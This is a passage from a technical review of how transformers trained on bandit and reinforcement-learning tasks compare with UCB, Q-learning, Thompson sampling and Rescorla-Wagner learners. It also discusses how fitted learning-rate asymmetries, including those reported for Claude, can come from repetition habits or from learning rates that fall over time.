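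Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, found that distilled networks stray only slightly from their source algorithms. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether decision-pretrained transformers meet two conditions that every posterior sampler satisfies, and rejected the hypothesis that they do in almost every test. These findings are compatible because the second paper's tests can detect very small errors.

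### How closely distilled networks copy their sources

Wu and colleagues chose three source algorithms whose choice probabilities and internal quantities they could compute exactly. One is a version of UCB for four machines that pay 0 or 1. This algorithm plays the machine with the highest value of m + 1.5√(ln(t + 1)/n), where m is the machine's average reward, n is the number of times the algorithm has played it, and t is the total number of plays.

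Another is Q-learning, which works in small worlds with five states and three actions. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.2 [r + 0.9 max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is the value of the best action in the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest value, and one time in ten it picks at random. Without the term for the next state, this would be the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2.

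The last source is a Bayesian planner. It has to identify which of four targets is the hidden one, using six noisy tools that each carry a penalty for use. The planner keeps a probability for each target, updates it by Bayes' rule after each tool result, and works backward through all possible future results to decide whether using another tool is worth the penalty. The researchers passed the planner's scores through a softmax to give the network probabilities to copy.

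For each source, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict the source's choices on freshly generated records. Each record had at most 16 plays for UCB, 16 moves for Q-learning, and four tool calls for the planner. They never gave the network the source's counts, values or probabilities. The table gives averages over five training runs and, for comparison, the same measurements on untrained networks with random weights.

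| Measure | Network | Planner | UCB | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the source's choice probabilities | distilled | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| | untrained | 0.760 | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| Error in the decoded state | distilled | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| | untrained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Error in the decoded update | distilled | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| | untrained | 0.691 | 0.308 | 0.216 |
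| Distance on longer records | distilled | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| | untrained | 0.732 | 0.481 | 0.490 |

The distances are total variation distances, so at 0.009 the network and UCB differ, on average over histories, by less than one percentage point in the probability they give to any machine or group of machines. That average could come from a tiny difference on every history or from a completely different choice on about one history in 110.

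Small errors also add up when the network plays by itself, because one different choice changes all of its later inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that if the network's and UCB's random draws are matched as closely as possible, the chance of any mismatch in a run is at most the sum of the expected distances on each trial. If the average distance of 0.009 also holds on the histories that the network itself produces, at most about 14% of its 16-trial runs would depart from UCB's.

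Comparing rewards would have been a much weaker test than comparing choice probabilities. An untrained network's choice probabilities were 0.49 away from UCB's, but it earned only 0.031 less reward. With so few plays, UCB mostly explores. After 16 plays, its bonus for a machine it has played three times is about 0.33 larger than its bonus for one it has played five times, so it often chooses a machine just because it has played it less. A player who chose at random would do almost as well. Many papers on trained transformers offer matching regret as evidence that the network has learned an algorithm, but nearly any network would pass that test on a task like this one.

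### What the probes found

After training, Wu and colleagues froze each network and fitted a linear probe to predict the source's state from the network's internal activity. For UCB, the state is the number of plays and the total reward of each machine; for Q-learning, it is the table of values. The results table gives errors as fractions of each quantity's spread, so a probe that always guessed the average would have an error of 1. Errors were around 0.01 for the distilled networks.

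Decoders can find patterns that have little to do with the network, so the researchers ran two controls. When they trained the decoder on states from other histories, its error was about 1. When they replaced the rewards or results in the network's input with those from other histories, the error rose above 1 for the planner and Q-learning and to 0.74 for UCB. UCB was affected less because half of its state is the number of plays, which the network can still count from the list of choices.

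The update measure applies the source's update rule to the state decoded before a trial and compares the result with the state decoded after it. For Q-learning, an untrained network has an error of only 0.216, although its decoded states are nearly worthless. This is probably because one reward changes a single entry of the value table, so a decoder that returns almost the same table every time breaks the update rule only slightly. The distilled network's error is far lower, at 0.017, but this adds little evidence beyond the state measure, because if the decoded states before and after a trial are both nearly right, the change between them must be too.

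These results bring us much closer to a correct answer at the state level. They also rule out the player from the first section who looks up every history in a table. Four machines with two possible rewards allow 8¹⁶ histories of 16 plays, about 280 trillion, and the network did well on histories it had not seen. The probes don't show whether the network uses the decoded quantities to make its choices. Testing that would require changing the decoded count for machine A inside the network and checking whether the choice changes as UCB's would.

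The implementation level remains unknown, and according to a proof in the same paper, decoding the counts accurately can't reveal it. A transformer can run UCB by updating the counts trial by trial, with one layer of computation per trial, or by using attention to add up all the trials at once, which takes at most three layers however many trials there are. Both versions make the same choices and contain the counts. The trained network has six layers and handles 16 trials, so it must combine several trials per layer. It would therefore be wrong to read the UCB formula as a step-by-step account of what the network does, with one update after each reward.

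### Longer records

When Wu and colleagues doubled the length of the records to 32, the distance from the source grew by 0.010 for UCB and 0.051 for Q-learning. For the planner, it grew by 0.013 when five to eight tool calls were allowed instead of one to four. The increase was largest for Q-learning in all five training runs. The researchers had predicted this based on whether each algorithm's state is a sum over trials.

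UCB's counts and totals are sums, so the order of the trials makes no difference. The same is true of the planner's probabilities after taking logarithms, because each tool result contributes a fixed amount of evidence. Order matters in Q-learning because each update uses values that earlier updates produced. Suppose a learner moves between two states, X and Y, with a reward of 0 for moving from X to Y and 1 for moving from Y to X, and all values start at 0. If the learner goes from X to Y and back, the value of the move from X stays at 0 and the value of the move from Y becomes 0.2. If it starts at Y, the move from Y again gets 0.2, but the move from X then gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, because Y already has a positive value. To compute this, a network has to work out the updates in sequence. The only general construction in the paper uses one layer's worth of computation per step, which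 a six-layer network can't provide for 16 steps, let alone 32. The distilled network must therefore use some approximation or shortcut, which the experiment does not identify. The network also works less well on records longer than those in training.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Wu and colleagues did not distill, lies in between. Its values depend on the order of rewards, but a machine's value never depends on the value of another machine or state. A transformer can compute that value in a few layers by counting how many times the learner has played the machine since each reward and then taking the weighted sum of the rewards. A network distilled from Rescorla-Wagner should therefore stay more accurate on long records than one distilled from Q-learning.

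For the planner, the researchers also separated the effect of the number of tool calls in the record from the effect of the number the task allowed. In tasks that allowed eight calls, the distance was 0.024 before the first call and 0.058 after the eighth. Raising the stated limit when the budget made the extra calls irrelevant shifted the network's choice probabilities by 0.010 to 0.014. Most of the increase in distance therefore comes from longer records.

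Psychologists usually fit models to records of hundreds of trials, and nobody has shown that these networks follow the algorithms they were trained on for that long. But a researcher can pool many short runs instead, because a thousand 16-trial runs of one network are as good as runs from a thousand identical subjects.

### Two properties of every posterior sampler

Lee and colleagues presented decision pretraining as a way to get posterior sampling without approximations or hand-derived updates, but their proof covers only a perfectly trained network. Chen and colleagues asked what happens with ordinary-sized networks and limited data.

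The study used a broad definition of a posterior sampler. A network qualifies if there is some prior over tasks, and some rule for choosing when the task is known, such that the network's choice probabilities are the average of that rule over the posterior. In Thompson sampling, the rule is to pick the best machine. Since any prior is allowed, a network's failure to qualify can't be explained by an unusual prior.

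The definition implies a property called sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that histories with the same sufficient statistic should produce the same choice probabilities. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the posterior. For machines with fixed payoff rates, the number of plays and total reward of each machine are enough. In the first four trials of the earlier five-trial example, A paid, A didn't pay, B didn't pay, and A paid. Thompson sampling then chooses A with probability 0.80, whatever the order of those four trials. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2 chooses A with probability 0.78 after the original order, but 0.82 if both misses come first and both wins last. If a network's choice probabilities change while the summary stays the same, its state must include more than the plays and totals.

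When rewards are normally distributed with known noise, a posterior sampler uses only the number of plays and the total reward from each machine's history. It must therefore treat a machine that gave rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 the same as one that gave 0.5 twice.

The other condition is the martingale property, which requires a posterior sampler's current probability to equal the average of its possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. After a single win on A, with all payoff rates equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is the better machine is 2/3. If the learner plays A again, the chance of a reward is 2/3. A win would raise the probability that A is better to 3/4 and a miss would lower it to 1/2, so the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If it plays B, the chance of a reward is 1/2, and the probability that A is better becomes 1/2 after a win and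 5/6 after a miss, which also averages to 2/3. A higher average would mean that the probability for A was expected to rise, and a Bayesian would already have included that rise in the current probability.

### How the networks did

Chen and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit task. The Gaussian task has five options with normally distributed rewards, the Bernoulli task has five options with rewards of 0 or 1, and the linear task has ten options with two features each. Training used 80,000 tasks for the first two kinds and 800,000 for the linear one.

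The ordinary decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) predicts only actions. The martingale test also requires imagined future rewards, so the researchers built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling to predict the next choice and its reward.

To test invariance, they drew 5,000 tasks with one record each and compared the network's choice probabilities before and after a change that kept the summary the same. They either sorted the trials by reward, smallest first, or replaced each machine's rewards with random ones that had the same average. The second change makes no sense for rewards of 0 or 1, so they didn't use it in the Bernoulli task. To test the martingale property, they had the network generate 5,000 continuations of one fixed starting record, up to 450 trials long.

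| Network | Trained to predict | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | best action | all failed | not possible |
| DPT′ | best action and its reward | all failed | all failed |
| GDPT | Thompson sampling's next choice and reward | all failed | all but two failed |

"Failed" means the test rejected the property at the 5% level. Both exceptions were tests of GDPT on the Bernoulli task that started from records the network had collected itself. The p-value was 0.099 with 50 recorded and 100 imagined trials, and 0.094 with 100 recorded and 400 imagined trials. The other 13 tests in that group rejected the property, some narrowly.

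Sensitivity to trial order doesn't fully explain these failures. A standard transformer receives position information and has to learn to ignore it, so Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ that can't use order. They removed the position information, let every trial attend to every other, and averaged the results. Sorting the trials then made no difference, as the design guarantees, but replacing the rewards still changed the choices in every test on the Gaussian task, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Such a network can still respond to individual rewards in the wrong way, for example by giving a very large reward less than its full weight in the total.

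### How much the failures prove

With 5,000 pairs, a p-value near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ need not mean the deviation is large. Suppose that sorting raises the probability of choosing machine A by 0.001 on average, and that the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.01. The p-value would be about 10⁻¹², even though no experimenter would notice such a difference in the network's play.

For DPT on the Gaussian task, the published p-value for sorting a given record of 50 trials is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹². By the test's formula, the average change was about a third of the standard deviation of the individual changes, measured in the combination of machines that shows the change most clearly. The p-value doesn't determine the absolute size of the change, because it would be the same for an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.003 as for an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

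The invariance test can also miss order dependence, because it averages the change in each machine's choice probability over many tasks. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli tasks, every machine is equally likely to be the best one. If a Rescorla-Wagner learner treats all five machines alike, sorting changes its choice probabilities on nearly every record, but its average probability for machine 3 is 0.2 both before and after. The test would therefore miss this learner's heavy dependence on order. A rejection on these tasks means that sorting affected some machines more than others on average, perhaps because the network favors machine 3 slightly when the large rewards come last. This shows that the network isn't an exact posterior sampler, but it could come from a minor quirk of training. It also doesn't measure how strongly the network weights recent rewards, which a psychologist would want to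 know. In the linear task, the options have different features, so the changes need not cancel.

The altered records were also unlike anything in training. A 500-trial record in perfect ascending order is almost impossible. The replacement rewards came from a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.58, whereas real rewards in the Gaussian and linear tasks varied around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ideal network would handle such records correctly, but the training loss hardly depends on them, so a network could stay close to Thompson sampling throughout its own play and still handle them incorrectly.

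The martingale test partly avoids this problem because the network generates its own continuations, but the test has a different flaw for DPT′. The network learned to predict the reward of the *best* action, and it uses this prediction as the reward for whichever machine it simulates playing. In the example with one win on A, the best machine has an average payoff rate of 3/4, so a perfectly trained DPT′ would simulate wins too often on both machines. The expected probability for A after one simulated trial would then be 0.653 instead of 0.667. A test with 5,000 continuations would easily detect this difference, so the perfectly trained network would fail.

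GDPT is a fairer test because its training rewards came from the machines that Thompson sampling had played. The Gaussian task may still have a mismatch of priors like the one in Lee and colleagues' comparison, with uniformly distributed payoffs and a Thompson sampler that assumes normally distributed ones. An exact copy would then use one prior for its choices and another for its imagined rewards. The two priors can agree in the Bernoulli task, where both exceptions occurred. But the priors can also agree in the linear task, where GDPT failed every time, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

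For a fitting study, the most important measure is the distance between the network's choice probabilities and Thompson sampling's. Chen and colleagues plot this distance, but their text says only that it is positive. On the Gaussian task, it stayed above zero for DPT′ and GDPT on fixed records, even though both lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling did. Knowing that the distance is positive doesn't establish whether it is typically closer to 0.01 or to 0.2, and part of it could again come from the sampler's prior.

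For comparison, Wu and colleagues measured the size of an order effect in a planning network they had trained from rewards instead of by distillation. Changing the order of the evidence shifted the network's choice probabilities by 0.014 on average. A network with an effect this small violates the invariance condition but would still be a good approximation to a learner that satisfies it.

### Other losses and greedier networks

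The loss in decision pretraining, called cross-entropy, is what makes Thompson sampling the target. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what the same training data would produce with other losses. (They are not the Wang and colleagues of the temporal-difference experiments.)

Suppose a shop wants to learn the best price for a product, and on the evidence so far it is 10 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. A network trained with cross-entropy to choose between the two prices would charge 10 about 70% of the time and 20 otherwise, which is posterior sampling. If the network instead outputs a single number and is trained on squared error, the best answer is the mean, 13. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, 10, because raising the price slightly would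 increase the error with probability 0.7 and reduce it with probability 0.3. The task and labels are the same in all three cases, but only the first network explores by varying its choices at random.

Averaging over possible answers can prevent a learner from ever finding the right one. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a seller faces one of two markets, each with probability 1/2. If the price is a, average demand is 2 − a in one market and 0.8 − 0.2a in the other. The best prices are 1 and 2, so a network trained with squared error starts at their average, 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both markets, so the seller can't learn from sales which market it is in. The probabilities therefore stay at 1/2 and the price at 1.5 forever. The seller loses 0.25 per period in the first market and 0.05 in the second.

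The trained networks did not get stuck like this in the experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trained network behaves like the ideal rule plus some random error, and that the error moves the price enough to reveal which market it is. On this account, the error lets the network learn. A researcher who modeled the network as an exact posterior averager would wrongly predict that it gets stuck.

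Wang and colleagues also compared trained networks directly with the ideal rules, in tasks with few enough possible environments to compute the posterior exactly. The choices nearly matched, and the differences grew as the number of possible environments increased. On a bandit task with 20 machines and four possible environments, the network had less regret than exact posterior sampling and made better choices in the early trials. On a linear bandit task, it had less regret than posterior averaging, the ideal rule for that task. They conclude that the network can be greedier than posterior sampling while exploring more than posterior averaging.

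A softmax over expected rewards has a parameter for greediness, the inverse temperature, but plain Thompson sampling has none. If a network trained to imitate Thompson sampling ends up somewhat greedier, a softmax model might fit the network's choices better than Thompson sampling does, just because the inverse temperature can be adjusted to match.

Wang and colleagues identify a source of error that experimenters can reduce, which is that the network trains on records of another player's choices but in use sees a record of its own. After 50 of 130 training rounds, they began to mix in records the network had produced, until these made up two thirds of each new batch. On bandits and other tasks, regret was clearly lower than for a network trained without these records. Performance was worse when only a tenth of the records were the network's own than when the share was larger. Anyone who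 trains a transformer to serve as a known case for model fitting should probably do the same, because the model will be fitted to the network's own play.

### Which transformers can serve as known cases

How closely the network must match its source algorithm depends on how much the models that the fit must distinguish differ. In the five-trial example, Rescorla-Wagner and Thompson sampling differed by 0.12 before the third choice and by 0.02 before the last. A network that is 0.018 away from its source can substitute for it on histories where the models differ by 0.12. Where they differ by only 0.02, the network's error is about as large as the difference between the models, so a wrong conclusion about which model fits could result from that error.

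| Transformer | Policy level | State level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from UCB or the planner | known to within about 0.02, on short records | probable, from decoding | unknown |
| Distilled from Q-learning | same, but much worse on longer records | probable, from decoding | unknown |
| Decision-pretrained | near Thompson sampling in reward, distance unclear | not plays and totals alone | unknown |
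| Single layer trained on the SARSA update | known, with an outside choice rule | known | known for the update |

Liang and Lai's single-layer network, in the last row, gives the most complete answer, but it is the least like a language model because it performs only the update. For most purposes, the distilled networks of Wu and colleagues are the best compromise. They work from the full history and make their own choices, and how far they differ from the source algorithm has been reported. Decision-pretrained networks are riskier because they may not be running Thompson sampling, so a fit that identifies a different algorithm may be correct.

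Knowing the training recipe doesn't replace these measurements, because the same recipe leads to different learners. A distilled network can learn faster than its source if the experimenter subsampled the training records. Depending on its loss, a network trained to predict the best action will sample, average or take the median. Networks with the same design may follow the ideal rule closely on some histories and poorly on others. A network distilled from UCB can therefore be called a UCB learner only if measurements show that it is close to UCB.

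An experimenter can easily measure how closely the network's policy matches its source's by comparing their choice probabilities on any history. The comparison should include the histories that the fit will use, at the same lengths. A network that is far from its source is still of some use, because its probabilities are known exactly even when no short formula describes them. Without assuming anything about what the network learned, a researcher can check whether the fitted model predicts those probabilities on new histories.

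## What would learning-rate models report about these transformers?

If a transformer has copied a Rescorla-Wagner learner well, a Rescorla-Wagner fit should return the learner's true learning rate, because the fit uses the same formula that produced the choices. If a transformer instead weighs evidence as a Bayesian would, its effective learning rate falls as rewards come in, so a single fitted rate can't match it throughout. Many researchers also fit one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. Such a fit can give very different rates for a learner that treats the two alike, and the researcher would then report an optimism that the learner doesn't have.

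### One learning rate, two mechanisms

A learner can compute a Rescorla-Wagner value without storing it, because the value is a weighted sum of past rewards. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, write out the full sum, including the starting value, for their own bandit task. For one machine with the starting value Q₀, it is

Q = (1 − α)ⁿ Q₀ + α Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ rₖ

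where r₀ is the newest reward from that machine, r₁ the one before it, and so on back to the first.

A transformer can compute this sum in a single step with attention, which gives each position in the input a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the positions' contents. Suppose the reward from k plays ago has the score ln α + k ln(1 − α), an extra position holding the starting value has the score n ln(1 − α), and the other machine's trials have scores so low that their weights vanish. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The exponentials are α(1 − α)ᵏ for the rewards and (1 − α)ⁿ for the starting value, and they add up to exactly 1, so the output is Q.

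With α = 0.3 and four rewards, the weights are 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10 from newest to oldest, and 0.24 for the starting value. If the starting value is 0.5 and the rewards were 1, 1, 0, 0 from oldest to newest, the output is 0.37, which is also the result of four successive updates. An earlier layer has to supply the counts n and k, but no part of the network carries a running value from trial to trial or compares a reward with an expectation.

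The incremental learner and the lookup make identical choices, so with enough data a fit returns 0.3 for both. That number correctly describes how fast old rewards lose their influence, but psychologists usually mean more than this by a learning rate. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) points out that researchers have linked the model to dopamine activity in the brain. On that reading, α scales a signal the brain sends after each surprise. The lookup has no such signal, and its α only sets how steeply the attention scores fall with age.

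The two mechanisms can give different choices if the record drops its oldest trials, as it did in Laskin and colleagues' long runs. An incremental learner's value still reflects the rewards from those trials, but a lookup limited to the last 16 plays of a machine leaves out everything older. At a learning rate of 0.1, those older plays carry 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the weight. At a rate of 0.3 they carry only 0.3%, so the difference would be very hard to detect.

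### A learning rate that falls

A Bayesian learner who starts with all payoff rates equally likely, and has seen s wins in n plays of a machine, expects it to pay with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). The next reward r changes this expectation to

new mean = old mean + [1/(n + 3)] × (r − old mean)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls with experience, from 1/3 for the first reward to 1/4 for the second and 1/22 for the twentieth. At any point, the rate is the same for good and bad surprises.

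Because the rate falls in just this way, all rewards get equal weight and their order makes no difference. The table compares the Bayesian mean after each of four rewards with the value under a fixed rate of 0.3. Both learners start at 0.5.

| Rewards in order | Bayesian learner | Fixed rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.76, 0.53, 0.37 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.47, 0.63 |

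After two rewards, the learners have almost the same value, because the fixed learning rate of 0.3 lies between the Bayesian learner's first two rates, 1/3 and 1/4. After four outcomes, the Bayesian learner is back at 0.5 in both rows, while the fixed-rate learner is at 0.37 in one and 0.63 in the other.

A fixed learning rate fitted to the Bayesian's choices depends on how long the record is. The Bayesian's rate averages 0.22 over the first five rewards from a machine, 0.11 over the first 20 and 0.04 over the first 100. A fit wouldn't return exactly these averages, because some trials affect the choices more than others. But a longer experiment should still give a lower rate for the same learner, so a researcher who compared two networks on records of different lengths could report a difference in learning where there was none.

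The fitted learning rate also depends on the training tasks. If the payoff rates in training follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the ideal learner's rate is 1/(a + b + n + 1). Uniform payoff rates (a = b = 1) give 1/3 for the first reward. If a = b = 10, most machines pay between 30% and 70% of the time, and the first rate is 1/21. Two decision-pretrained transformers with the same design and loss could therefore get very different fitted learning rates because one trained on machines with more similar payoff rates. If payoff rates drifted during training, old rewards would become less informative, so a learner should keep its rate from falling to zero, and a fixed rate could describe it well.

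Chen and colleagues found that actual decision-pretrained networks respond somewhat to the order of trials, so a fitted learning rate may partly reflect a real weighting toward recent rewards. An intermediate rate can also come from a distilled network that averages over sources with different rates. The fitted rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

UCB gives a more extreme example. It tracks each machine's plain average reward, which is equivalent to using learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In Wu and colleagues' 16-trial records with four machines, a typical machine gets about four plays, over which these rates average 0.52. A Rescorla-Wagner fit to their distilled network might therefore return a learning rate near one half, which would normally indicate a learner with a very short memory, even though UCB weights all of a machine's past rewards equally.

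### How well model comparison separates the two

Ostwald and colleagues tested whether model comparison can tell a Bayesian learner from one with a fixed learning rate. In their task, one button wins with probability s and the other with probability 1 − s. A win on the left is therefore the same evidence as a loss on the right, so the learner needs only one estimate of s for both buttons. They proved that the Bayesian learner makes the same decisions as a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose rate before trial t is 1/(t + 1). The rate for the first reward, which the learner takes into account before trial 2, is again 1/3.

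Their three candidates were the Bayesian learner, the fixed-rate learner and random responding. Both learners always decide on the button with the higher estimated payoff, and an error parameter sets how often they press the other one by mistake. The researchers simulated 60 players at each of nine error levels for the Bayesian learner and at each of 81 combinations of error level and learning rate for the fixed-rate learner. Each player completed ten blocks of 30 trials.

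The comparison reliably identified the Bayesian learner when the error parameter was below 0.4. Above that, the choices were so noisy that the comparison selected random responding instead. It also identified the fixed-rate learner for most parameter combinations. Parameter recovery was less successful. The fits recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well, but above 0.5 the average estimate barely changed with the true rate.

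The failure for learning rates above 0.5 follows from the decision rule. At these rates, one win on the left button moves the estimate for that button above 0.5, whatever it was before, and one loss moves it below, so the learner repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. Learners with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical decisions on every history, so no amount of data would distinguish them. A softmax rule avoids this problem in principle, because its choice probabilities depend on the size of the difference in value.

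Model recovery also worked well partly because the researchers searched only for learning rates between 0.1 and 0.9. At a rate of 0.001, the Rescorla-Wagner learner would weight all the rewards in a 30-trial block nearly equally, and would choose the same button as the Bayesian whenever the evidence for the two buttons wasn't tied. Without the lower limit, the comparison would have depended on those ties and on the penalty for the extra parameter.

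Ostwald and colleagues then ran the task with 60 people. The Bayesian model fit 44 of them best, and the Rescorla-Wagner model fit the other 16, with learning rates from 0.10 to 0.67. If the researchers had left out the Bayesian model, they would probably have assigned learning rates to those 44 people too. Anyone who fits a transformer should include a falling-rate learner among the candidate models, which is easy to do because its rate has no free parameter.

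### Separate rates for good and bad surprises

A popular extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model has two learning rates, α₊ for rewards that are better than expected and α₋ for rewards that are worse. When the fitted α₊ is higher than α₋, researchers call this a positivity or optimism bias. They have reported it in adults, adolescents, rodents and macaques, according to Godara.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, applied this model to language models and to transformers trained specifically on bandit tasks. In their first task, they told Claude, Anthropic's language model, that it was visiting four casinos, each with two slot machines. A win paid half a dollar. In two casinos, one machine paid 25% of the time and the other 75%; in another, both paid 25%; and in the last, both paid 75%. Claude visited each casino 24 times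 in random order. Before each choice, it received a list of all its earlier choices and their results.

Over 50 runs, Claude's average loss compared with the best choice fell from $0.09 on the first trial to $0.05 on the last. The researchers fitted models with one and two learning rates to each run. Based on BIC scores, the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.94 among the models compared. Its learning rates were 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. Earlier work had found a similar but smaller gap in people doing the same task. Seven other language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, also showed the asymmetry.

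In the second task, Claude also learned what the other machine would have paid. For the machine it hadn't chosen, the asymmetry reversed, with a higher learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, because the player learns more from results that support its choice. In the third task, someone else made half of the plays, and Claude saw only the results. The fitted rates for Claude's own plays were 0.36 and 0.08, while a single rate was enough for the other player's.

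To test whether this pattern is rational, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the same kinds of tasks. Reward was the only training objective, and the researchers drew each machine's payoff rate uniformly between 0 and 1 for every training episode. They then froze the weights and fitted the same models to the networks' choices. The table gives the candidate sets and the winning models' posterior probabilities.

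| Task | Models compared | Winner for Claude | Winner for the trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own results only | one rate; two rates | two rates, 0.94 | two rates, 0.97 |
| Results of both machines | four rates; two rates (confirming, disconfirming) | two rates, 0.93 | two rates |
| Some plays by someone else | four rates; three rates | three rates, 0.78 | three rates, 0.85 |

These figures come from the published version, which calls the model Claude 1.2. In an earlier preprint, Schubert and colleagues called it Claude 1.3 and gave the trained transformers a posterior probability of 0.99 on the first task. The other results differ little between the two versions.

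The trained transformers lost less reward than Claude or people, and they showed the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of training produces approximately Bayes-optimal play. They conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

A Bayes-optimal player's beliefs about a machine depend only on its wins and losses, and a win or a loss moves the player's mean estimate by the same fraction of the gap between the result and that estimate. If the transformers played close to optimally, the unequal fitted learning rates describe something other than how they update their beliefs. If they did update asymmetrically, they weren't following the Bayesian rule, and their training gives less support to the claim that asymmetry is rational.

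The training may also have encouraged play that was not optimal over the whole task. According to the preprint, the researchers discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, and the casino changed at random between steps. With four casinos, a reward on the next visit to the same casino counted on average half as much as a reward now. Trying the less familiar machine helps only on later visits, so this kind of training favors players who settle on a machine early and stay with it.

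The posterior probabilities compare only the models in the candidate set, so they can't rule out other explanations. In a single run, a probability of 0.94 corresponds to a BIC difference of 5.5 points. If a third model scored ten points better than the two-rate model, the two-rate model's probability would drop below 0.01. Schubert and colleagues didn't fit a Bayesian model, though they mention in a footnote that others have used such models for these tasks. None of the models they fit had a learning rate that falls over time or a tendency to repeat choices.

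### Repetition mistaken for asymmetry

Unequal learning rates make a machine look better just because the player has played it. Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. With repeated play, its estimated value settles on average where the upward and downward changes cancel, at

Q = p α₊ / [p α₊ + (1 − p) α₋]

With equal rates, this is p. With the rates fitted to Claude, 0.86 and 0.08, the estimated value of a machine that pays a quarter of the time settles at 0.78, and that of one that pays half the time settles at 0.91. An unplayed machine keeps its starting value. A player with these rates therefore tends to stay with whichever machine it is playing, even a bad one. If a player repeats its choices for some unrelated reason, fitting a model without a repetition term can give unequal learning rates, because they produce the same behavior.

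Katahira (2018) demonstrated this error in simulations, and Sugawara and Katahira (2021) extended the work in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*. They simulated players who learned at a rate of 0.5 from both good and bad surprises but also had a choice kernel, a habit of repeating recent choices. Fitting the two-rate model to these players' choices produced a clear positivity bias. The opposite error also occurred. When the simulated players had rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and no habit, fitting a model with one learning rate and a choice kernel produced a false habit of repetition.

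Sugawara and Katahira recommend a hybrid model with both features. In their simulations, fitting this model greatly reduced the false asymmetry and still recovered the real one. They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two conditions. When people saw only the results of their own choices, fits of the two-rate model showed a positivity bias, which disappeared in the hybrid model. The choice kernel had to cover several past choices, because a small but significant bias remained when it covered only the most recent one. An analysis that assumed no particular learning formula also showed no asymmetry.

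A habit of repeating one's own choices could produce all three of Schubert and colleagues' patterns. In the simulations, it created a false confirmation bias when players saw both machines' results. It would also explain why the asymmetry disappeared when someone else made the choices, because the habit can't affect those trials and unequal rates wouldn't improve the fit. A symmetric learner with this habit should therefore give the same result, though Schubert and colleagues took the disappearance as evidence that having control changes how Claude learns.

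They ran Claude at a sampling temperature of 0, which could have strengthened such a habit. At this setting, a language model always gives its most probable answer, so if two machines look about equally good and Claude slightly prefers the one it played last, it will choose that one every time.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the learning rates. They add, citing a 2022 review, that experiments on people had not yet supported any rival interpretation. But Sugawara and Katahira's experiment, published the year before that review, seems to have supported one based on repetition.

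Some reported asymmetries may still be real. Sugawara and Katahira reanalyzed two older data sets. The first, from Palminteri and colleagues' 2017 study, had 20 people in each of two conditions. In the hybrid model, the positivity bias vanished for people who saw only their own results, and the confirmation bias became much weaker for those who saw both machines' results. The second data set came from a study of 16 people choosing between safe and risky options. They learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and this result held up in the hybrid model.

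### Falling rates mistaken for asymmetry

A falling learning rate can also be mistaken for an asymmetric one. Godara simulated Bayesian learners who saw both machines' results, then fitted the model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The fitted rates showed both positivity bias and confirmation bias, although the learners had neither.

Godara explains this by how often players switch machines. Take two machines that both pay with probability p, and a learner with a single rate α that sees both results on every trial. If Δ is half the average squared difference between the two estimated values, then after each trial

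Δ becomes (1 − α)² Δ + p(1 − p) α²

The first term pulls the values together, and the second reflects the chance results that push them apart. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the typical gap between the values settles at 0.16. For α = 0.01, it settles at 0.05, but only after on the order of 50 trials. A learner whose rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore keeps its wide gap for some time, and single results hardly change it. During that time, the learner switches less often than one with either rate held constant. A model with fixed rates can reproduce such infrequent switching only if its rates are unequal.

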